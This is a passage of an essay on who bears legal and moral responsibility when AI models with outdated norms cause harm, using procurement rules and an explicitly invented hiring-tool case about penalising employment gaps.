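The open-weight licences also give developers little power to withdraw an old model. The Apache licence is permanent as long as the user follows its terms. Meta can end a user's Llama licence for a breach, and the user must then delete the model, but the model's age isn't a ground for termination. Llama's rules forbid unlawful discrimination in areas such as employment and credit, so a company that used the model to discriminate could lose its licence in addition to being held liable in court.

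These terms bind only the companies that agreed to them. A rejected job applicant has signed nothing with OpenAI or Meta, so the terms can't remove the applicant's rights. The Product Liability Directive also bars makers from using a contract to limit or exclude their liability to an injured person.

Contracts can still determine which company bears the cost. Suppose an employer pays $40,000 to settle a job applicant's discrimination claim over a hosted model's recommendations, and it paid the provider $6,000 in fees over the previous year. If the contract caps liability at 12 months' fees, the employer could recover at most $6,000, even if the model clearly caused the discrimination. If it had used a Llama model under Meta's licence instead, it would probably recover nothing, and it might have to pay Meta's legal costs if the applicant sued Meta too. The customer therefore has a stronger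 financial reason than the developer to check for outdated norms, although the developer knows more about how the model was trained.

A large enough customer can demand different terms. A new contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the US government, overrides conflicting terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

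### When a government changes the norms it asks for

The US government has used its contracts to change the norms it expects of language models, including some it already uses. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that requires the models agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) tells agencies how to apply the order.

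New contracts must include the requirements. Where practicable, agencies should also add them to existing contracts before using an option to extend those contracts. The Department of Energy (2026) has applied the policy to contract modifications as well as new contracts.

Suppose an agency bought an assistant in 2024 that uses a pinned model, and the contract comes up for extension in March 2027. The agency should add the neutrality terms before extending it. If staff then report answers that violate those terms, the vendor must correct the problem or risk losing the contract. It could switch to a newer model, or keep the old one and add a filter or a line to the system prompt. The rules require corrections in some cases but don't require regular updates to the model.

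Vought's memo also tells agencies to request documents such as model cards, but its list doesn't specifically include a training cutoff. Agencies don't have to apply the requirements to free open-source models. They should check such a model before using it, but the memo doesn't tell them to check it again as it ages.

GSA softened the standard in its own contract clause, which took effect on 19 October 2026. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that most of the language about unbiased AI is gone. Vendors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models prioritise accuracy and objectivity when users ask for facts or analysis. Contracting officers can choose to add the clause to existing contracts.

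Under the clause, a vendor has seven days to report a material change that makes a model significantly more biased, less safe or less accurate. But a frozen model can go out of date without any change for the vendor to report. The government can also run its own tests, including for "unsolicited ideological content", and suspend a model at any time. It could therefore reject a model that met its standard a year earlier and hasn't changed since.

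The privacy group EPIC (2026) and three other organisations objected to an earlier draft of the clause. They argued that undefined standards of neutrality could pressure developers to change their models to suit each administration. GSA removed much of the wording they disliked but kept its power to test models for bias using criteria it chooses.

Vought's memo expires on 11 December 2027 unless the government extends it. If it expires, a vendor that retrained its model to comply might have weights that still reflect an abandoned policy, while one that changed only the system prompt could delete the added lines in a few minutes.

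## Who is morally responsible for a dated model

A court can decide who must pay for a harm without deciding who deserves the blame, and many harms never reach a court. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* distinguishes blame for what has already happened from a duty to prevent or repair harm from now on, which someone can have without deserving any blame.

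### An invented hiring tool

The following case is invented. In 2023 a developer releases an open-weight model that has learned from decades of career advice that a gap in work history is a warning sign. In 2024 a two-person consultancy fine-tunes the model on recruiters' ratings of 40,000 job applications. Many of those recruiters also distrusted gaps. The consultancy uploads the result to a hosting platform for anyone to use.

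In 2025 a software firm builds the fine-tuned model into a hiring tool that scores applications from 0 to 100. A company that runs care homes pays $9,000 a year for the tool and interviews applicants who score at least 70.

In 2027 the national association of recruiters tells its members to stop counting career gaps against applicants, because so many people take time off to look after relatives. Most employers agree, and the care company stops asking about gaps in interviews, but nobody checks the tool. In 2028 a researcher shows that the 2023 model marks down applicants with gaps, and the developer adds a line about this to the model's web page. The software firm doesn't read the page, and the care company doesn't know which model its tool contains.

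In 2029 Elena applies for a job after spending two years nursing her father. She scores 65 and gets no interview. Without the gap, she would have scored 72.

### Five grounds for responsibility

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the "problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). When many officials contribute to a government's decision, it is hard to say which of them is morally responsible for it. Thompson preferred to judge each person by whether they helped cause the outcome and whether they acted knowingly and freely, rather than simply blaming whoever is in charge or everyone together.

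The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computers in 1996. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) explain in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* that she considered people blameworthy only if they both caused a harm and were at fault. They add that reusing models makes the problem worse, because many people worked on each ready-made part.

Causing the harm is the first ground for responsibility. Suppose the original model takes 3 points off for Elena's gap and the consultancy's training takes off another 4. Either deduction alone would have put her below 70, so the developer and the consultancy can each say she would have been denied an interview anyway. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, rejects this excuse because it would work for both of them, leaving nobody responsible. He counts an action as a cause if it would have been necessary in the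 absence of any other sufficient cause. By this test, both parties caused the rejection.

Another applicant might have scored 75 without a gap. Either deduction alone would have left him with an interview, but together they bring him down to 68. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that a risk can come from how several companies' technologies interact, and may not appear until somebody uses the finished system. A real model's deductions would also be much harder to separate than these.

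A second ground for responsibility is that a party could have foreseen the problem. The consultancy and the software firm knew the model would score job applications, so they could foresee this kind of harm more easily than the developer could.

Knowing about the problem now is a separate ground for responsibility, but neither the developer nor the care company knows all of it. The developer knows that its model marks down gaps but not who uses it, while the care company knows that the norm has changed and doesn't know that its tool still applies the old one. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, call the limit of what each party can see its "accountability horizon". A company usually knows the parties it deals with directly, and perhaps the parties they deal with, but little beyond that.

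The remaining grounds are being able to fix the problem and profiting from the tool. It seems fair that whoever earns money from a tool should pay to check it, even though profiting isn't a fault. The table applies all five grounds to the case.

| Ground | Developer | Fine-tuner (the consultancy) | Integrator (the software firm) | Employer (the care company) | Hosting platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
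| Caused the rejection | Partly | Partly | Yes, by choosing the model | Yes, by relying on the score | Barely |
| Could foresee it | In general terms | Fairly well | Well | Fairly well | In general terms |
| Knows about it now | Knows the model's fault, but not who uses it | No | No, but could easily find out | Knows the new norm, but not the tool's fault | No |
| Can fix it now | Not in copies already downloaded | Not in copies already downloaded | Yes | Yes, by not relying on the score | Can only post a warning |
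| Profits from the tool | Indirectly | Hardly at all | Yes | Yes, by saving staff time | Indirectly |

The grounds for responsibility point to different parties. The consultancy made the larger deduction but earns almost nothing from the tool and can do little about it now. The developer knows most about the fault but can't reach the copy inside the tool. The software firm is the only party that deals with both the model and the employer, but it doesn't know about the researcher's finding and may not know about the employer's new policy.

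### Developers, because ageing is foreseeable

One way to settle the matter is to hold the developer responsible:

1. A developer is responsible for harms of a kind that it could foresee and could have reduced at reasonable cost.
2. In 2023 the developer could foresee that people would use its model for years and that some norms would change in that time.
3. It could have reduced the harm cheaply, for example by stating the training cutoff and recommending a date for review.
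4. The developer is therefore responsible for harm that the model's dated norms cause.

Many experts would put most of the responsibility on developers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 experts about 24 risks. For nearly all of the risks, the median rating was "highly" or "primarily" responsible for developers of general-purpose models, and at most moderately responsible for users. One expert reasoned that developers choose a model's design and default settings. But a view about who should manage AI risks in general doesn't show who is to blame for one old hiring tool.

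The main difficulty is with the second premise. The developer could foresee that norms would change, but not that recruiters would stop counting gaps in 2027 or that a care company would use the model to score applications. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) notes that a company that builds a model for one task will know its final use, whereas many uses of a general-purpose model are hard or impossible to foresee.

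Thompson argues that an executive can be responsible for an employee's mistake without having foreseen that particular mistake, as long as the executive should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. Similarly, the publisher of a road atlas can't predict which roads will close, but knows that some will, and prints the year on the cover so that drivers can decide whether to trust the atlas. Elena's employer couldn't make that decision about the tool, because it carried the software firm's name but no date.

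This reply supports a duty to put a date on the model, describe its limits and publish faults that testers find, but it doesn't make the developer chiefly responsible for every later rejection. Similarly, the publisher isn't responsible for a driver who ignores the date on the atlas.

Standards of care can also change. Cooper and colleagues observe that programmers once excused many errors as inevitable "bugs", but that new norms and better tools can turn the same errors into negligence. Few people would have criticised a developer for leaving out a review date in 2023, but a developer that did so in 2029, after years of evidence that old models stay in use, would have a weaker excuse.

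### Deployers, because they know local norms

Another position puts the responsibility on the organisation that uses the tool:

1. Anyone who knows, or could easily find out, that they are treating people by a wrong standard, and who could stop, is responsible if they continue.
2. The care company knows the current norm for hiring in its field, because it changed its own interviews in 2027.
3. It could find out how the tool treats gaps, and it could stop relying on the scores at any time.
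4. The care company is therefore responsible for continuing to apply the old norm.

People who build AI systems often take this view. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 AI engineers and found that they readily acknowledged possible harms but usually thought somebody else should deal with them. One machine translation engineer believed that "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". Another compared his work to making the equipment that makes pipes, which somebody else turns into gun barrels. The interviews show how responsibility gets passed along a supply chain, but they are weak evidence that it belongs at the end, since the engineers benefit from that conclusion.

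Cobbe and colleagues give a good reason to doubt that customers should answer for the design of a supplier's model, because customers usually can't see how the supplier trained and tested it. If a rule makes them answer for it anyway, some may give assurances they have no basis for. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) raises a similar concern, that risk management suffers when software companies pass responsibility to users who lack practical control.

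But the care company could test the model without seeing inside it. It could take 50 old applications with gaps, change the dates to close the gaps, and compare the scores. This would take an afternoon, and the company had a clear reason to do it when it changed its interviews. Cobbe and colleagues were also writing mainly about models that run on a supplier's computers. Here the software firm has the weights and can examine them, so the care company could have asked it to run a more thorough test.

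This defence works only for norms that the employer knows have changed. The tool may also apply a dozen outdated norms that nobody at the care company has thought about, and it would be unreasonable to expect the company to test for all of them without help.

If Elena complains, a manager may tell her that "the system" turned her down. Nissenbaum called this scapegoating the computer, and compared it to blaming the bullet for a shooting. The tool produced the score, but people at the care company decided that anyone below 70 wouldn't get an interview.

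### Shared responsibility, with duties set by role

The last position divides the responsibility:

1. Several parties helped cause the harm, and no single one had all the knowledge and control needed to prevent it.
2. What someone is responsible for should depend on what they contributed, what they could know and what they could change.
3. These things differ between developers, fine-tuners, integrators, employers and hosting platforms.
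4. Each party therefore has its own duties, and is to blame if it neglects them.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes almost exactly the criteria in the second premise. Cobbe and colleagues also argue that accountability should follow what each company does in the supply chain, regardless of how its contracts label it. Some companies will then be responsible for more than others, and some will not be responsible for anything.

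*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) applies the idea to design choices. It compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides, whose odds the developer set by choosing the data and training. A company that builds a product on the model makes further choices. In the paper's example, a chatbot misses signs of a planned school shooting because it was designed without memory between messages, so responsibility shifts from the model's developer toward the chatbot's designers. By the same reasoning, the software firm in the hiring case is responsible for building a tool that scores people year after year without checking whether norms have changed.

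For open models, Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) also recommends spreading duties across the companies that train, adapt and use them. The table shows one way to do this in the invented case.

| Party | Duty | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | State the training cutoff and publish dated norms that testers find | Published the 2028 finding, but only on the original model's page |
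| Consultancy | Name the original model, and say who rated the examples and when | Named the model but left out the recruiters |
| Software firm | Follow news about the model, test the tool every year and warn customers | Did none of this |
| Care company | Check the tool when hiring policy changes, and let applicants appeal | Changed the policy but not the tool |
| Hosting platform | Show a developer's warning on the pages of derivatives too | Showed it only on the original model's page |

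On this view, the software firm and the care company deserve most of the blame for Elena's rejection. Both could have prevented it in 2029 with little effort, and each was either being paid or saving money. The others deserve some blame for making the problem harder to notice, but less.

The parties also have a duty to Elena now. In voluntary guidance published in 2026, the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, asks companies to deal with harms they cause, contribute to or are directly linked to through their business relationships. The steps include tracking whether a fix worked and helping to remedy the harm. The care company could offer Elena an interview and reconsider everyone else with a gap whom it has rejected since 2027. The software firm could help by rescoring the applications.

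A serious worry about sharing responsibility is that everyone will leave the work to someone else. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each company can plausibly blame another and it is hard to tell who has the power to repair the harm. *No One to Blame* (2026) lists gaps between organisations among the conditions that make it impossible to hold anyone accountable for AI.

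Specific duties make it harder to shift blame. If a contract requires a software firm to test its tool every year, anyone can check whether it did. The philosophers Braham and van Hees think, in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2009), that people are "too quick" to conclude that no individual is responsible when several act together.

Thompson suggests appointing particular people to watch for structural faults and recommend changes. If they neglect to do so, it will be clear who is to blame for the next failure. Overseers need both knowledge and independence, which can conflict. The software firm's engineers know the tool best, but they are less independent because their employer would have to pay for a replacement. An outside auditor would be more independent but would rely on the engineers for information. A reasonable compromise would be for the care company to appoint one of its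 own managers as overseer and require the software firm to share its test results with that manager.

The parties also need a way to combine what they know. Widder and Nafus suggest model cards that each later company can add to. The consultancy could have written that its ratings came from recruiters who distrusted gaps, and the software firm could have added that its tool scored job applications. The developer's 2028 warning would then have appeared next to the tool's actual use. However, a card could have helped Elena only if someone read it, and some of the engineers Widder and Nafus interviewed saw model cards as tedious paperwork, and companies often left them to contractors.

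### If the developer no longer exists

If the developer went bankrupt in 2026, its part in the harm would be the same, because it made its choices in 2023. A manager who left the training cutoff out of the documentation to save time would still be to blame. But nobody at the company could answer questions, publish the 2028 finding or train a replacement. The developer position may therefore be right about the past, but it doesn't identify anyone who can help the next applicant.

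Bankruptcy is foreseeable too, particularly for a young company. A developer can prepare for it by publishing its rating guidelines and test results at release, or by leaving them with an organisation that is likely to last longer. Anyone who takes the foreseeable ageing of models seriously should therefore expect more preparation at release from a developer that may soon close.

The care company's position as employer changes less, because it can still test the tool and stop using it. It does have a better excuse for not knowing about the fault if nobody published the finding.

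If duties depend on roles, somebody has to take over the developer's duties when it closes. The software firm is the natural choice because it picked the model and earns money from it. Once the firm learns of the closure, it should maintain the model, replace it or tell its customers that nobody is maintaining it. A company that bought the developer's records should also make them available.

The hosting platform could mark the model as having no maintainer, but this wouldn't reach everyone who uses a downloaded copy. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) notes that researchers have done relatively little to document which organisations depend on each other to build AI systems, so perhaps nobody knows whom else to warn.

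### If the employer is a small charity

Now suppose the employer is a charity with four staff that runs a lunch club and got the tool for free. None of the staff are technical, and the charity has little money and no influence over the software firm. Thompson holds that people are responsible to the extent that they could have acted otherwise, and that we should consider which alternatives they realistically had. The charity had few, so the case for blaming it as the deployer is weaker.

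But a small employer may find it much easier than a large one to give up the tool. If the charity gets 25 applications a year, someone can read them all in a day, while the care company might get 3,000. The charity's size excuses it for not investigating the model, but not necessarily for letting a score decide whom to interview.

The developer's responsibility hardly changes, because it knew no more about charities than about care companies. It still had a duty to write warnings that people without technical training could understand.

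Under shared responsibility, the software firm takes on more of the work. It still has a duty to test a tool it gives away, especially if it advertises the donation or gains useful data from it. The charity would keep the simpler duties of telling applicants about the tool and passing on their complaints.

### If people disagree about the norm

All three positions assume that marking applicants down for employment gaps is wrong. Suppose instead that recruiters in 2029 are evenly split on this. Some say that counting gaps is unfair to people who look after relatives, while others believe that applicants with gaps are more likely to leave within a year.

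The developer then has no clear duty to remove the old norm, and removing it would mean choosing a side for thousands of employers. It does have a duty to say how the model treats gaps. The employer has to make the choice, and the case for holding it responsible becomes stronger because it knows the job and can explain its reasons. A care company that considered the arguments and chose to count gaps hasn't been careless, even if its choice is mistaken.

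Thompson recommends describing a harm as precisely as possible before assigning responsibility for it. People who disagree about whether Elena should have got an interview could still agree that somebody should have decided whether her gap counted. In the invented case, nobody did. The software firm and the care company can share the blame for that failure whether or not the gap should have counted.

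Shared responsibility also needs a fair way to settle the dispute. Cooper and colleagues draw on the political scientist Mark Bovens, who defines accountability as an obligation to explain oneself to a "forum" that can ask questions, pass judgment and perhaps impose penalties. In this case the forum might include applicants with résumé gaps as well as recruiters, since the people with the most to lose would have no say if only the companies took part.

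### If the employer keeps the old norm on purpose

Suppose the care company runs the test in 2028, sees that applicants lose 7 points for gaps, and keeps the tool because it dislikes hiring people with gaps. The company then knows about the penalty, controls whether the tool is used, and intends the result, so the case for holding the deployer responsible is at its strongest.

The model's age matters much less in this version. The care company could have got the same result by telling a new model to take off 7 points. It would be odd to blame the developer for failing to warn an employer about something the employer already knew and wanted. The developer might still be to blame for rejections made before the company ran its test.

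The software firm's responsibility depends on what it knows. If the care company asks it to keep the old model when other customers move to a new one, the firm can't claim ignorance. It also can't excuse itself by saying the care company would find another supplier, since every other supplier could say the same. It could refuse, or at least make the practice harder. Widder and Nafus describe a team that removed parts of its software to make it harder to turn face detection into facial recognition, though the team knew a determined customer could still do it.

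Keeping an old norm isn't always wrong, particularly if people disagree about it. An employer that tells applicants it counts employment gaps is easier to defend than one that hides this choice behind a score, because the applicants can object or apply elsewhere.

### If an update brings norms that the community rejects

Finally, suppose the software firm replaces the model in 2028 without asking its customers. The new model ignores gaps but gives higher scores to applicants who promote themselves confidently, because the people who rated its training examples liked that. The care homes are in a region where most people consider boasting rude. Elena now scores 73, but a modest applicant with ten years' experience falls from 74 to 66 and doesn't get an interview.

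The update fixed one outdated norm but introduced another that local people had never accepted. This is a problem for the view that the developer should simply keep its models up to date. The new model's developer and the software firm are partly responsible for the harm caused by the new norm. A duty to deal with ageing models should therefore include telling customers what else an update changes and letting them refuse it.

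The deployer position looks better here, since the care company knows how local people talk about themselves. But the company had no chance to use that knowledge, because the firm changed the model without asking. The company can be responsible only once it could have noticed the change. If the duties were shared, the firm would announce the update, the care company would test it on past applications, and the two would agree on a correction, such as an instruction to ignore self-promotion.

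A community's rejection of a new norm doesn't always justify keeping the old one. If most people in the region objected to an update because the new version no longer marked down gay applicants, the care company would still owe those applicants fair treatment, and the developer or the software firm might be right to refuse to supply the old version.
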